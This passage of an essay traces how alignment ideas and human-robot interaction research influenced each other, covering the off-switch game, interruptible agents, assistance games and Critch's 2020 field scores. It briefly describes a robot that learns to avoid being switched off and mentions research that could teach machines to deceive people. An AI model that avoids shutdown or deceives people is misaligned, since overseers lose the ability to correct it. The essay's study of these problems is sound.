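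Research on shared autonomy came close to the idea behind the off-switch game. Some participants in Javdani and colleagues' study fought against the robot's help, even though the researchers had already included a designer-chosen penalty for overriding the user. "The Off-Switch Game" instead examines whether a robot with no such penalty in its reward would accept being overruled because it is unsure what the person wants. If roboticists had kept raising the penalty until users stopped complaining, they might have built good robot arms without ever investigating whether uncertainty could make a robot defer.

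The shutdown problem has an everyday version. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. When it rains, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it learns to stay indoors, although fetching boxes matters more. A warehouse engineer could have run into this without any interest in superintelligence. But Orseau worked at DeepMind and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks, so in practice it was people worried about catastrophe who wrote the problem down. The warehouse problem also leads to learning algorithms that interruptions don't bias, and not obviously to a robot that reasons about why a person would press the button.

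So somebody would very likely have asked about misspecified goals anyway. There is no comparable record of people coming close to asking about shutdown incentives, and those who did ask, from Turing onward, were usually thinking about machines more intelligent than people.

### How much later

The assistance game itself might have been delayed only briefly. In July 2015, Javdani and colleagues ended their paper by acknowledging that their model ignored how users adapt to assistance. They hoped to fix this by extending it "as a stochastic game", which is an MDP with more than one player. The assistance game is also a stochastic game. Their reason was practical, since people had changed how they steered once the robot began to help.

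In 2016, the same year as the first assistance games, Yanan Li and others published a game-theoretic model of people and robots in physical contact. As Losey and colleagues describe it, the robot's objective combined its distance from a planned path with the effort made by each side. The robot learned the weights of these terms from the person's pushes and became less stiff when the person pushed harder. It learned how firmly to follow the planned path, but not whether the path was right. Still, the work is a second sign that roboticists were turning to games at that time, and it seems reasonable to guess that, without concern about catastrophe, a game with a hidden objective would have appeared a few years later than it did.

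There is also a good argument that concern about catastrophe mattered. Hidden-goal MDPs were available for nine years, and in that time nobody in assistance research modeled the person as a player who might teach, or asked whether the assistant would let itself be stopped. Researchers did so once they had framed the question as one of value alignment.

Even a moderate delay could have mattered. If Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons had come five years later, large language models would have arrived before the method had its early tests on robots and games. Companies might have found another way, better or worse, to make the models usable.

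Any estimate of how much later the off-switch game would have appeared without concern about catastrophe would be made up. It is also unclear what a history without that concern would look like, because Turing's talk and Wiener's warning are both older than HRI as a research field. Wiener was also writing about the control systems of his own day as well as powerful future machines.

### One researcher in both fields

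Several of these near misses are less independent than they look, because the same people worked on them. Siddhartha Srinivasa co-wrote Javdani's paper and most of Anca Dragan's early ones. Dragan then co-wrote the first papers on assistance games, the off switch, inverse reward design and physical corrections. When one of these papers cites another, the citation often reflects what an author already knew, so it isn't evidence that two fields reached the same idea separately.

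Dragan, like these ideas, moved from robotics to AI alignment. She finished her doctoral work on legible motion at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 2015 and became a professor at Berkeley that year. In 2016 she published the assistance-game paper with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. She became one of CHAI's principal investigators and worked with Waymo, the self-driving car company. In early 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The 2025 paper on building houses still lists her at Berkeley.

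She told the news site TechCrunch in February 2024 that her interest in value alignment had started with her doctorate, which was about robots that infer people's goals and make their own goals clear. She also said that work on present-day problems and work on catastrophic risks don't exclude each other, and that the technical remedies for the two are often hard to tell apart.

This supports the view that, at least for her, the robotics came first and the concern about catastrophe later. But she was recalling this just after taking a job in AI safety, so her account might make the move from one to the other look more direct than it was. The second point is more awkward for any tally of motives, because if the same person sees a method as a way to make a robot arm less annoying and as a way to make advanced AI safer, there may be no good answer to which motive produced it.

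Setting aside all work from Berkeley and Srinivasa's group helps identify which ideas arose independently. A substantial body of work remains: hidden-goal MDPs, Horvitz's program, coactive learning, the French work on rankings, the video game companions and Singh's work on reward design. Together, these cover uncertainty about goals, learning from small improvements, learning from comparisons and the gap between a written reward and the intended one. They don't cover the off switch or, except in research on optimal teaching, the person who teaches because the robot is learning.

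### Ideas that went back to robotics

Some ideas moved from alignment to HRI. When Losey and colleagues formulated the robotics problem of learning from pushes, they drew on an alignment paper to describe the ideal solution. They noted in a footnote that the most general form of the problem is the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed, and that solving that game would also give the best policy for the human.

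By the mid-2020s the vocabulary had spread beyond Berkeley. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) cite assistance games and Christiano's work on comparisons, then ask whether aligning a robot's values with a person's helps the two work together, which alignment researchers had seldom tested. They were interested in trust and team performance, and one co-author came from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

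In their two experiments, a total of 54 people played a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. At each building, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot recommended whether to send an armoured robot in first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but a player who went in without it lost five points of health if a gunman was inside. People differ in how they weigh time against health, so two versions of the recommending robot inferred each person's weights with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. One adopted those weights as its own, while the other used them only to predict what the person would do. A third version assumed that the person's weights matched its own.

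When the robot started with a good estimate of what people in general want, adopting the individual's weights made no apparent difference to trust or performance. When it started without one, adopting them raised people's trust and their opinion of the team's performance, but the team's actual performance stayed the same. A robot whose built-in values are close to most people's may gain little from aligning with each individual, at least in a task with only two things to weigh.

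Bhat and Shi noted how little evidence of this kind existed. They treated value alignment as a question about teamwork in a military setting and did not mention the long-term concerns that had made the term familiar. Alignment researchers had stated the idea partly out of concern about catastrophe, but it had become useful to people with other concerns, much as earlier robotics research had been useful to alignment.

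### Critch's scores

If the methods are so entangled, does research on them reduce catastrophic risk at all? Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields on that question. Andrew Critch worked at CHAI, and by existential safety he meant preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. He calls the scores "entirely subjective", and they are one person's judgment from before the spread of chatbots. Three of the fields bear on the methods here:

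| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Minimising side effects | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

The highest score for helpfulness was 8, for interpretability and for accountability in machine learning.

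Critch valued HRI mainly because it makes researchers think about real people, with their desires and vulnerabilities. He thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers moved into the field. He also thought a person facing a robot with too many joints to track was like a society facing AI systems too complex to follow. But he was concerned that HRI research can also teach machines to deceive people, and he had seen some research intended to do so.

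He gave preference learning a low score because of who he thought would use it. He expected companies to model customers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He argued that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time to agree on treaties. He worried more about many aligned systems serving people with conflicting aims than about one machine misunderstanding one person.

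Critch's scores of 6 and 1 are better read as forecasts of what each research community will do with its results. The gap can't be a judgment on the mathematics, because the two fields share it. Critch's list of exemplary HRI papers includes the first paper on assistance games, and his list for preference learning includes the paper on reward-rational choice. Both papers are about inferring a reward from what a person does. Dragan co-wrote seven of the nine papers on the HRI list and three of the six on the preference learning list.

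Several people objected, including Paul Christiano, who replied that Critch had passed over the standard case for alignment, which is that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. He added that aligned systems could help people negotiate agreements. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful and obedient agent doesn't automatically make society healthier, and that systems should be structured so that other people can see they are fair.

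Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended most of the papers on the preference-learning list on Critch's own terms. He argued that governments will demand, for example, that AI systems be fair or never pass themselves off as human. Nobody can write those demands as formulas, so developers will need to train systems toward behaviour that people can recognise but not define, which is the purpose of learning from comparisons and corrections. A commenter called Nisan doubted that the market would do enough by itself, because a product can pass internal review and avoid lawsuits without being aligned well enough to be safe if it were much more capable.

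Much of this depends on how large each person thinks each risk is, as Christiano observed. But Critch's reasoning also bears on whether preference learning needed concern about catastrophe to develop. He scored it almost zero for neglect because the advertising industry has always wanted it. Another commenter, who thought work on fairness would need preference learning, could accept that such incentives would produce the necessary progress anyway.

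Later events fit the commercial half of this forecast well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback, and a huge number of people used it. This is weaker evidence that the market would have developed the method without concern about catastrophe, since some of the people who developed it were among those most worried about catastrophe.

### Safety research with other motives

A good deal of AI safety research outside robotics is also not motivated by concern about catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed AI safety research and found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems. They argue that tying AI safety too closely to existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead people who reject predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures too.

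Their leading examples are interpretability and robustness to adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Both bear only indirectly on robotics. A review of AI safety will also tend to miss work like the legibility papers, which were presented as contributions to collaboration rather than safety. Counting papers by their stated motive therefore probably understates how much work done for other reasons alignment research could draw on. The count also can't settle what would have happened without concern about catastrophe, because a field can contain many papers with everyday motives and still owe some of its central questions to a few people who were worried.
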